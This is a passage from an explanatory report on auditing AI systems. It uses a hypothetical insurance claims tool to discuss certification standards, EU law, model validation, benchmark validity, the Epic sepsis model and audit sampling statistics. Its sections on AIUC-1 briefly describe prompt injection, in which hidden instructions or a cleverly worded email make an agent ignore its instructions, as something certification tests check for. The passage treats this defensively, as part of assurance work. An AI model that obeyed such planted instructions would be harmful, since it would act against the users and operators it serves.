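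A pass can also be misleading. The criteria do not require an impact ratio of at least 0.8, but a vendor with a lower ratio must disclose it and justify the group's disadvantage. The call-centre software could therefore pass with its ratio of 0.72 if the auditor accepted the vendor's justification. A job applicant who saw only the certificate would probably assume that the auditor had found no serious bias.

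### Standards for organisations, services and agents

Many companies would rather be audited against a published standard than write their own criteria, partly because their customers already recognise the standard. Published standards cover quite different subjects.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself, and corrects what goes wrong. The organisation must also decide how to test its systems. But the standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so it can't set a maximum error rate for insurance claims or a pass mark for a medical chatbot.

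SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is an American report for which accountants examine the controls that service companies, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, have over customer data. The report gives those companies' customers assurance that the controls are well designed and work (Journal of Accountancy podcast summary, 2026). It always covers security, and the company can add other areas, including "processing integrity", which concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and timely. A SOC 2 report on the claims tool could show that only authorised staff can change the payment threshold, but it would not normally show whether 0.90 is a sensible threshold. The same podcast summary includes a concern about quality, because technology vendors now promise "fast and easy" SOC reports.

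AIUC-1, a standard from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to Bramwell's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), the standard draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but adds thousands of adversarial scenarios, which testers run at least every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, describes a yearly review of controls alongside the quarterly tests. Frequent testing is an advantage for agents because their underlying models may change several times a year.

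An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) obtained one for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarises what they know. Testers ran more than 900 technical tests on it, including tests for made-up answers and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. These tests are sensible for almost any agent, but they would not necessarily show whether aIQ Capture asks a tax specialist good questions or identifies the important part of the answer. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certification was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks.

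In 2023 the professional institute of German accountants published IDW PS 861, an AI auditing standard based on ISAE 3000. The company describes its system, and the auditor examines it against criteria on law and ethics, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor may examine only whether the company's measures are suitable at a given date, or also whether they worked over a period. Because performance is one of the criteria, this standard comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 to addressing whether a system does its job, although somebody still has to decide how good the performance must be.

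### Laws and the developer's own claims

The EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, could serve as audit criteria. The insurer's tool is probably outside this category, because the Act lists insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, inform users, and allow for human oversight. The systems must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for their intended purpose. Lam and colleagues observe that the Act links testing to risk management, so a provider has to justify the measures it tests with.

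"Appropriate", like "fair", is open to interpretation, so two auditors could disagree about whether a 3% error rate is acceptable in a hiring tool. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting technical standards that give more detail. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself create this presumption. An auditor who works from a draft should name its version and date in the report, because the final text may differ. Even final standards are unlikely to set an error rate for every kind of system, so providers will probably have to choose and defend many of the figures themselves.

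A developer's published claims can be better criteria than any of these standards, because they may address exactly what the reader wants to know. The insurer's promise of fewer than 2% wrong payments is short, measurable and about the tool itself. But the insurer chose that figure, and if its competitors manage 0.5%, the regulator might want it to do better even though an auditor could conclude that it has kept its promise. Many developers' claims are also too vague to audit. A vendor that advertises "human-level accuracy" would first have to specify which humans, doing which task.

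Each kind of criteria would give the insurance regulator different evidence about the claims tool. The EU row assumes, for comparison, that the Act's high-risk rules cover the tool.

| Source of criteria | What a good result would support | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The insurer manages its AI in an orderly way | How many payments are wrong |
| SOC 2 | The controls over the service are well designed and, if the report covers a period, worked during it | Whether the payment threshold is in the right place |
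| AIUC-1 | The tool recently withstood a set of attacks and common failures | Whether it judges claims as an assessor would |
| IDW PS 861 | The tool, as the insurer described it, met criteria that include performance | Whether the performance target was strict enough |
| EU AI Act | The tool met the legal requirements for a high-risk system | Whether its "appropriate" accuracy is enough for this regulator |
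| The insurer's own claim | Fewer than 2% of payments were wrong in the period | Whether 2% is good enough, and anything the claim doesn't mention |

### The AICPA and AIUC certification

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has teamed up with AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the announcement on 19 October. The two organisations describe the certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

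The joint certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 half. It is taking comments on new criteria for controls until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November it proposed changes to the criteria for how a company describes its system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Companies that obtain the joint certification early may therefore have to meet different criteria when they renew it.

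Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense. For an agent that answers customers' emails, SOC 2 work could establish that nobody can rewrite its instructions without approval, and AIUC-1 tests could establish whether a cleverly worded email makes it ignore them. But "comprehensive" overstates what the combination covers, because a company whose agent processes refunds would still need to find out how often it refunds the right amount.

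### What is a management-system certificate worth?

A certificate for a management system is not evidence that a particular model works. Suppose the insurer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It sets a 2% limit on its tool's error rate, measures the rate every quarter, finds that it is 3%, records the failure, and assigns a manager to fix it by March. The insurer has done what a good management system requires, but its tool is still making too many wrong payments. A small competitor with no written procedures would not qualify for the certificate, even if its tool had an error rate of 1%.

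The certificate still has some advantages over a test of the tool. A test result can go out of date as soon as the insurer changes the tool, whereas a company that routinely measures errors and repairs faults is more likely to notice if a new version is worse. Certification can also cover an organisation with hundreds of models that would be too expensive to test individually every year. And some failures start with management, such as when staff lower a threshold to clear a backlog and nobody has the job of stopping them.

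Even firms that sell these services tend to present management certificates as one half of a pair. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1, recommends pursuing ISO/IEC 42001 for high-level governance and, in parallel, AIUC-1 for the security of the agents themselves. It adds that companies with an ISO certificate have a head start on AIUC-1 because some of the controls overlap. Schellman (2026), the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1, also describes the two standards as complementary. Both firms gain if clients buy two certificates, but the split they describe between governance and agent security is reasonable.

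The insurance regulator could use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way. If the firm has tested the claims tool and found an error rate below 2%, the certificate gives the regulator a reason to trust the insurer's own quarterly figures for a while and to send the firm back less often. If nobody has tested the tool, the regulator should ask for that test before relying on the certificate.

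## What does it mean for a model to achieve its intended purpose?

A model achieves its intended purpose if it does a particular job for particular people, in particular conditions, well enough to be worth using. The claims tool might be advertised only as a way to "take the work out of small claims", which no test could disprove. Before an auditor can test whether the tool works, somebody has to restate its purpose as a claim that evidence could contradict.

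### From a purpose to a testable claim

A testable claim has to specify the task, the users, the conditions, a comparison and an acceptable amount of error.

| Part of the claim | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Handles small claims | Pays a claim at once or refers it to an assessor |
| Users | Insurers | Private customers who file claims, and the assessors who receive referrals |
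| Conditions | Everyday use | Phone and suitcase claims in all districts, with a payment threshold of 0.90 |
| Comparison | Better than manual work | A trained assessor who decides the same claim from scratch |
| Acceptable error | Highly accurate | Fewer than 2% of automatic payments are wrong |

Whether the tool does its job well can depend on what it is compared with, and this comparison is easy to forget. Suppose 3% of the tool's payments are wrong, and a careful assessor would refuse about 10% of all incoming claims. Paying every claim unread would make about 10% of payments wrong, so the tool is much better than no checking. It is slightly better than the insurer's old software if that got 4% wrong, but worse than the assessors it replaced if they get only 1% wrong when working at their normal speed.

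The right comparison depends on the decision. An insurer replacing old software should compare the tool with that software, while a regulator who might send the claims back to people needs to know how well people handle them. Comparing the tool with nothing makes sense only where nobody would otherwise do the job, such as interpreting for a patient at night in a hospital with no interpreter.

An error limit can also leave out part of the purpose. A tool that paid only the ten easiest claims each quarter and referred all the others could easily stay within the 2% limit but would be useless. The insurer's claim would be more complete if it also included a minimum share of claims, say 70%, that the tool pays without an assessor.

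### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, "including the specific context and conditions of use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition refers to the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, so auditors don't have to guess what the provider had in mind. If the claims tool's manual covered only phones and suitcases but its sales page promised to handle "any household claim", an auditor could reasonably test it on broken spectacles too.

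The EU AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. The EU's 2026 amendments left the definitions of performance and intended purpose unchanged, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

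The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds that are set beforehand and suit the intended purpose. Without this rule, a provider that found a 3% error rate could decide afterwards that 3% was acceptable.

A provider that writes its own statement of purpose can make it very narrow. This is one reason to also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse. Under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they should cover uses that the instructions don't provide for but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

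For example, the claims tool's manual might explain that a referral means only that a person should look at the claim. An assessor with 200 referrals to clear may start refusing those claims without reading them. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, 2022). An auditor who tested that software only on suitable photographs might correctly find that it achieved its purpose, but a police chief who read the report would learn little about the searches officers actually ran.

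### Does the system work at all?

Raji and colleagues argue that critics, lawmakers and auditors often assume that an AI system works and go straight to asking whether it is fair or explainable. They consider whether it works a primary question that often comes before the others. They reason that people can weigh the costs and benefits of a product that works, but that a product should not be on the market if it doesn't work.

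One of their cases began in 2014, when the BBC reported that international students were cheating on English exams in the UK by having other people take them. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to detect this. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Auditing whether the students flagged by the software had cheated was more urgent than auditing whether it treated nationalities equally, though both would have been worth doing.

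Hiring audits, including the audit of pymetrics, have the same gap. Raji and colleagues observe that these audits concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would normally pass the four-fifths rule if it had enough applicants, but it wouldn't help an employer find good staff.

Raji and colleagues used a database of reported incidents to select 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. Auditors who begin by measuring accuracy can miss that a task is impossible. For example, in 2020, researchers announced software that supposedly predicted criminality from a person's face. Even if its predictions had closely matched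 criminal records, this would not have shown that faces reveal criminality, because the records partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

There are reasonable objections to putting functionality first. Raji and colleagues admit that "working" is hard to define, because some intended uses are impossible and a vendor's specification may be too weak to solve the buyer's problem. Fairness is also sometimes part of whether a system works, since facial recognition that fails on darker-skinned women doesn't work for them. The paper is also partly out of date, since it treated fears of losing control of highly capable AI as extremely premature. Models have since become far more capable, and some now cause concern because they work so well. For a product with a single purpose, though, testing functionality first still seems right, and an auditor who doesn't test it should say so prominently.

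### How banks validate their models

Banks probably have the oldest well-developed practice for checking that models serve their purpose. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. It later developed broader guidance, SR 11-7 (2011), with the Federal Reserve. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together.

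In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, SR 26-2, 2026). Under the new guidance, developers generally begin with a clear statement of purpose, which helps them choose data, methods and tests. Validation then has three components. Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will fall behind on car loans.

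- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the evidence from its development. They might ask why the model gives weight to the age of a borrower's phone, or whether data from three good years can predict behaviour in a recession. Where a model's theory is hard to examine, they can compare it with other models or use techniques for interpreting its output.
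- **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare the model's output with what really happened. If the model predicted that 4% of a group would fall behind and 7% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank keeps checking whether the model performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, for example after it starts lending to students.

A model can match past outcomes by luck, and reviewing its design may reveal this. Its predictions must also be compared with actual outcomes, because only that will show whether a sensible design predicts badly. A model that passes both checks can still deteriorate later. The agencies also warn that an accurate model can be risky if a bank misapplies it. For example, a bank would need to analyse the new use and its limits before using its car-loan model for mortgages.

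The 2026 guidance is shorter and looser than SR 11-7, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies now consider it most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas the earlier threshold was $1 billion. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They narrowed the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods, and dropped detailed passages on subjects such as checking code and analysing cases where staff override a model.

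SR 26-2 also puts less emphasis on independence than SR 11-7, which dealt at length with validators' reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises it. The agencies still want objective experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed, but an outsider now has less reason to assume that a bank keeps its validators separate from its developers.

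SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to rely on their general risk management. If a bank ran the claims tool, the guidance would cover the model that scores claims but not the rented language model that reads customers' descriptions. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of such AI. The American Banker piece argues that the agencies were right to remove rules that didn't fit, but that putting nothing in their place is risky.

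Banks could still apply the three components to generative AI, though outcomes analysis would be harder. A bank can eventually see whether a borrower repaid a loan, but when a chatbot explains a mortgage to a customer, often no later event will show whether the explanation was good.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

Developers of language models mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the quality it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. The idea comes from psychology, where testers can't observe a quality like intelligence directly and have to infer it from people's answers.

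*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks this down into kinds of evidence that are easy to apply to the claims tool. Content validity concerns coverage, so a test of only typed descriptions would lack it because customers also send photographs. Criterion validity concerns agreement with an outside measure, so versions of the tool that score higher on the test should make fewer wrong payments. Scores should also correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones. A test of claims judgement that ranked models in the same order as a spelling test might be measuring spelling.

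Many benchmarks offer little such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered evidence of their validity.

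The validity of a test depends on what people conclude from its scores. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school maths problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of school maths, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had leaked into their training data.

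In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity by comparing how benchmarks rank models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that had technical problems or barely distinguished between models. Their clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks.

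This matters to auditors because, as Desai and colleagues note, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. A vendor could present a rising score as evidence that its hiring chatbot had become fairer when it had mainly become better at reasoning. Correlations alone can't show that a score reflects reasoning rather than fairness. The researchers caution that "bias" may cover several different things, which would also make bias tests disagree, and they did not separate out models' general ability. But the finding is a good reason to read a benchmark's questions before assuming that it measures what its name suggests.

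### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known example of a model that looked accurate but did its job badly is the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. Epic sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. The model scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals wanted a warning before their staff recognised the condition.

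Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the test. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They compared these cases with the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes, leaving out scores that came too late to be a warning. The model's AUC was 0.63.

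They also examined an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic had not miscalculated, but it had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic had essentially built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic had therefore measured how well the model agreed with doctors, but hospitals needed a warning before doctors recognised the sepsis.

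Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the threshold for each kind of user. This is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. Epic also said the model's purpose was to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss, and pointed to the 183 it had found. By that standard the model did some good, finding about one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

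Later studies helped explain the weak result. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that an analysis of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found the model did worse where patients were sicker. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another team's study of 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team included predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they already suspect a serious infection. The model seems to have relied on signs of the doctors' suspicions in the records.

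Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It dropped only slightly when they excluded predictions made after clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This time the results broadly supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

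The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Hospitals have good evidence that the new version can identify higher-risk patients early, but Wong and colleagues did not study whether fewer patients died. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

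### Models with no single purpose

The sepsis model has a single purpose, so people can argue about whether it achieves that purpose. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The language model inside the claims tool is probably one. Its developer can't set an acceptable error rate for reading insurance claims, because the developer may not know that anybody uses the model to read them.

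One approach is to audit each application. The insurer gave the language model a purpose when it built the model into the claims tool, so an auditor can fill in every row of the table for a testable claim and check the result against real payments. But thousands of companies may build on the same model, and most will never pay for an audit. This approach also works poorly for a chatbot that people use directly, since the same person may ask it for a recipe, help with a tax return, and advice on whether a rash is dangerous.

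The other answer is to audit what the developer claims, for example that its model writes working code or refuses to help people build weapons. One audit can then inform everyone who builds on the model. But the developer chooses its claims and can omit uses where the model is weak. Many claims also rest on benchmarks, which have validity problems. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly, so a claim that one model "reasons better" may mean only that it is better in general.

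What to audit depends on who will use the results. The insurance regulator needs an audit of the application, because even an excellent general model may misread descriptions of broken phones. A government worried about weapons would learn almost nothing about that danger from testing the insurer's tool, so it needs an audit of the developer's claims.

Neither kind of audit will cover a popular chatbot well if its developer makes few specific claims. In that case, auditors could use the EU's definitions. A developer that advertises help with tax returns has arguably stated a purpose, whatever it writes in its terms of use. If its records show that millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms, medical advice is a foreseeable use, and the auditor can test the answers even if the developer never promised they would be right.

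## How does an auditor inspect and test one system?

Once somebody has restated the insurer's promise as a testable claim, the auditor can start collecting evidence. Most of the evidence on the 2% limit will come from a random sample of payments. But the auditor can't use a sample to find out why the tool pays bad claims or to assess the staff who handle referrals, so an inspection also includes interviews, documents, logs and a visit to the claims department.

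### Learning how the tool works

An inspection often starts with a walkthrough, in which the builders trace one claim from the customer's form to the bank transfer while the auditor watches and asks questions. This is the auditor's best chance to learn about things nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention that on busy Mondays a colleague runs a script that pays every claim under $30. However, builders tend to describe the system they meant to build, so the auditor has to check what they say.

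Documents are more reliable than people's memories for establishing what the insurer decided and when, including whether it set the 2% limit before it saw any test results. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lets organisations adjust a pass mark after testing, but only with evidence and a written record.

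The auditor then traces some claims through the tool stage by stage. A customer might write that she bought her phone in 2025, and the language model might record 2015. If the other details were good enough, the tool could still pay her correctly, and a test of final decisions would count this as a success. But a similar misreading could cause a wrong decision on another claim. IMDA recommends testing the parts of an application even when its outputs look satisfactory, because correct answers can hide faults inside it.

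The auditor should also trace backwards, from transfers in the bank's records to the claims that caused them. An auditor who only follows claims forwards will miss any payment that has no claim behind it.

### Checking the data and the tests

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to check that the list of payments is complete. If the insurer lists 10,000 automatic payments and the bank's records show 10,240, the auditor needs to find the other 240, because testing the listed payments can't detect errors in the missing ones. The auditor should also check whether the claims used to test the tool were among those used to train it, which would make the test too easy.

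Next, the auditor repeats the insurer's own tests. The insurer's data scientist calculated that 1.4% of March's payments were wrong. If the auditor gets 1.9% from the same files, perhaps because the data scientist left out claims still in dispute, the regulator has less reason to trust the figures the data scientist produces after the audit. Repeating a test also shows how much its result varies. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so IMDA advises running at least part of a test several times.

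The insurer's tests cover only problems the insurer thought of, and past payments can't show how the tool would handle a trick that nobody has tried yet, so the auditor adds new tests. These could include one broken phone claimed under two names, a photograph of a photograph, or a description full of spelling mistakes. The auditor could also submit a genuine claim twice, changing only the customer's name.

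### Watching the tool in use

The auditor has to sit next to an assessor to see some of what the log leaves out. For example, the log may record that she refused a referred claim after 20 seconds, but not that she never looked at the photograph because the screen hides it behind a second tab. People are more careful when somebody is watching, so the auditor should compare how long decisions took during the visit with the times in the previous month's log.

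Logs cover every change to the tool, including the ones nobody mentioned. Suppose a manager lowered the payment threshold for three hours, and ten extra claims went through. A random sample of 1,500 payments would probably include one or two of them, but they would look normal. The log would show the change, unless someone had deleted the entry.

Complaints can reveal failures that left no other record. If a fault between the form and the tool loses some claims, they will appear in neither the payments nor the referrals, and the insurer will learn of them only from customers who ask where their money is. But many customers never complain, so the number of complaints doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

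### How many payments does the auditor have to check?

Suppose the auditor draws 500 of the quarter's 10,000 automatic payments at random, and assessors find that 6 are wrong. That is 1.2%, which is below the limit, but the result could be due to chance. If the tool's true error rate were 2%, about 13% of such samples would still contain six errors or fewer.

To allow for luck, the auditor can calculate an upper bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the sample. A standard way to do this is the exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson method. It finds the error rate *p* at which a sample this good would be rare:

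P(6 or fewer errors in 500 payments, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.05

The solution is about 2.4%, which is a one-sided 95% upper bound. An auditor who always uses this method will put the bound below the true rate in at most 5% of samples. Because 2.4% is above 2%, the auditor can't conclude that the insurer kept its promise. The sample doesn't show that the insurer broke it either.

If the auditor instead checks 1,500 payments and finds 18 errors, the rate is again 1.2%, but the upper bound is about 1.8%. The auditor can now conclude that the tool met the limit.

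If a sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of payments checked. This rule of three works because the chance of finding no errors in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no errors in 150 payments can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

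| Payments checked | Wrong | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound | Does it show the limit was met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% (1.98% before rounding) | Yes, just |
| 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | Yes |
| 500 | 6 | 1.2% | 2.4% | No |
| 1,500 | 18 | 1.2% | 1.8% | Yes |

A small sample takes less time to check, but the auditor will often fail a good tool. With 500 payments, the auditor can accept at most four errors, so if the tool's true error rate is 1.2%, it has only about a 28% chance of passing. With 1,500 payments, the auditor can accept up to 20, and the same tool's chance rises to about 73%. At ten minutes a claim, the larger sample takes assessors 250 hours instead of 83.

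The auditor should choose the sample size before seeing any results, because starting with 500 payments and adding more until the bound drops below 2% gives a bad tool several chances to pass.

The overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one part of the payments, so the auditor should break the results down by type of claim, and by customer group if that is in scope. Suppose 6 of 1,200 phone payments and 12 of 300 suitcase payments were wrong, which gives error rates of 0.5% and 4%. The insurer has kept its promise about payments as a whole, but at those rates the overall error rate would be about 2.3% if suitcases rose from a fifth of payments to half.

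### What the sample misses

This sample contains only claims that the tool paid, so the error rate does not count valid claims that the tool referred to assessors unnecessarily. If the tool referred 2,200 claims during the quarter and half of them were valid, about 1,100 customers waited for money that the tool could have paid at once. To measure unnecessary referrals, the auditor needs a second sample, drawn from the referred claims, and a criterion for how many are acceptable.

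The result also depends on the assessors, who make mistakes. If 30 of the 1,500 payments were wrong and the assessors missed 12 of them, the auditor would count 18 errors and pass a tool whose true error rate in the sample was 2%. Wrongly refusing good claims matters even more, because most payments are good. An assessor who did this to just 1% of the good claims would add about 15 errors that the tool never made.

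The auditor can reduce this problem by having two assessors decide each claim without knowing what the tool or the other assessor decided, and asking a senior colleague to settle disagreements. The auditor can also slip in some claims already known to be false and count how many the assessors catch, though neither method helps with a forgery that fools everyone.

A quarterly average can hide drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. The 18 errors might be 3 in July, 5 in August and 10 in September, from 500 payments each month. That rise could be chance, or customers may have found a trick that works. September's error rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.4%, so the auditor should examine that month's ten errors before telling the regulator that the tool is fine.

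### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

An assessor can judge whether the claims tool's decision is right or wrong. Many newer systems write summaries or hold conversations, and their errors are harder to define and count. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched a pilot to learn how people test such systems in practice. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

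Each application in the pilot had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test all of it, not just the model inside it or the company's procedures. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The Foundation did not ask to see the results, so the pilot is useful evidence about how to test an application but not about whether these 17 worked.

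Participants found it hard to decide what to test. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said that running tests and computing numbers was "the easy part". Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for offensive or dangerous content. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* explains that a model that does well on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company combines it with its own data and filters.

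Even a measure with a sensible name can be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in a summary, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A summary with an invented detail would fail the first test but could pass the second.

The pilot's hospital project shows how much the choice of test matters. Changi General Hospital had an application that read reports on bowel examinations, extracted eight facts such as the number and size of growths, and recommended follow-up under an American guideline. The hospital had been checking it with a general score for summary quality. Such a score may weight every fact equally, even though getting the number of growths wrong could make the whole summary useless.

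The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe checked an application's facts and recommendations separately. SoftServe used about 100 past reports for which experts had supplied the right answers, and wrote a program that applied the guideline to the facts to work out the correct recommendation. The application sometimes got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because other facts led to the same advice. A test of recommendations alone would have missed these errors. SoftServe's program did not cover some unusual cases, and the project's participants concluded that 100 reports were too few to capture how much such reports vary.

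### Making test data

In 13 of the 17 projects, participants had trouble finding or making relevant test data. Tookitaki, which sells software for detecting money laundering, had no client data it could use to test FinMate, an assistant that summarises suspicious cases and answers investigators' questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro invented cases instead. Resaro tested 400 summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 from records deliberately damaged with typing errors, missing entries or impossible values such as negative ages. It also wrote 300 questions for the assistant, including some that broke the rules, such as requests for other customers' personal information.

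Because Resaro had created the facts, it knew what a correct summary should contain. It could measure precision, the share of facts in a summary that were right, and recall, the share of required facts that the summary included. Invented cases can't show how often real cases contain damaged records, so they are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating the error rate in ordinary use. The testing took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's, and the computing cost a few hundred Singapore dollars. Resaro also had to write software to extract facts from FinMate's answers because their format was inconsistent.

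IMDA's later guidance suggests at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. These numbers are practical for a first check, but they support only modest conclusions. Even if 50 questions are a fair sample of what users ask and the system fails none of them, an auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 6%, by the rule of three.

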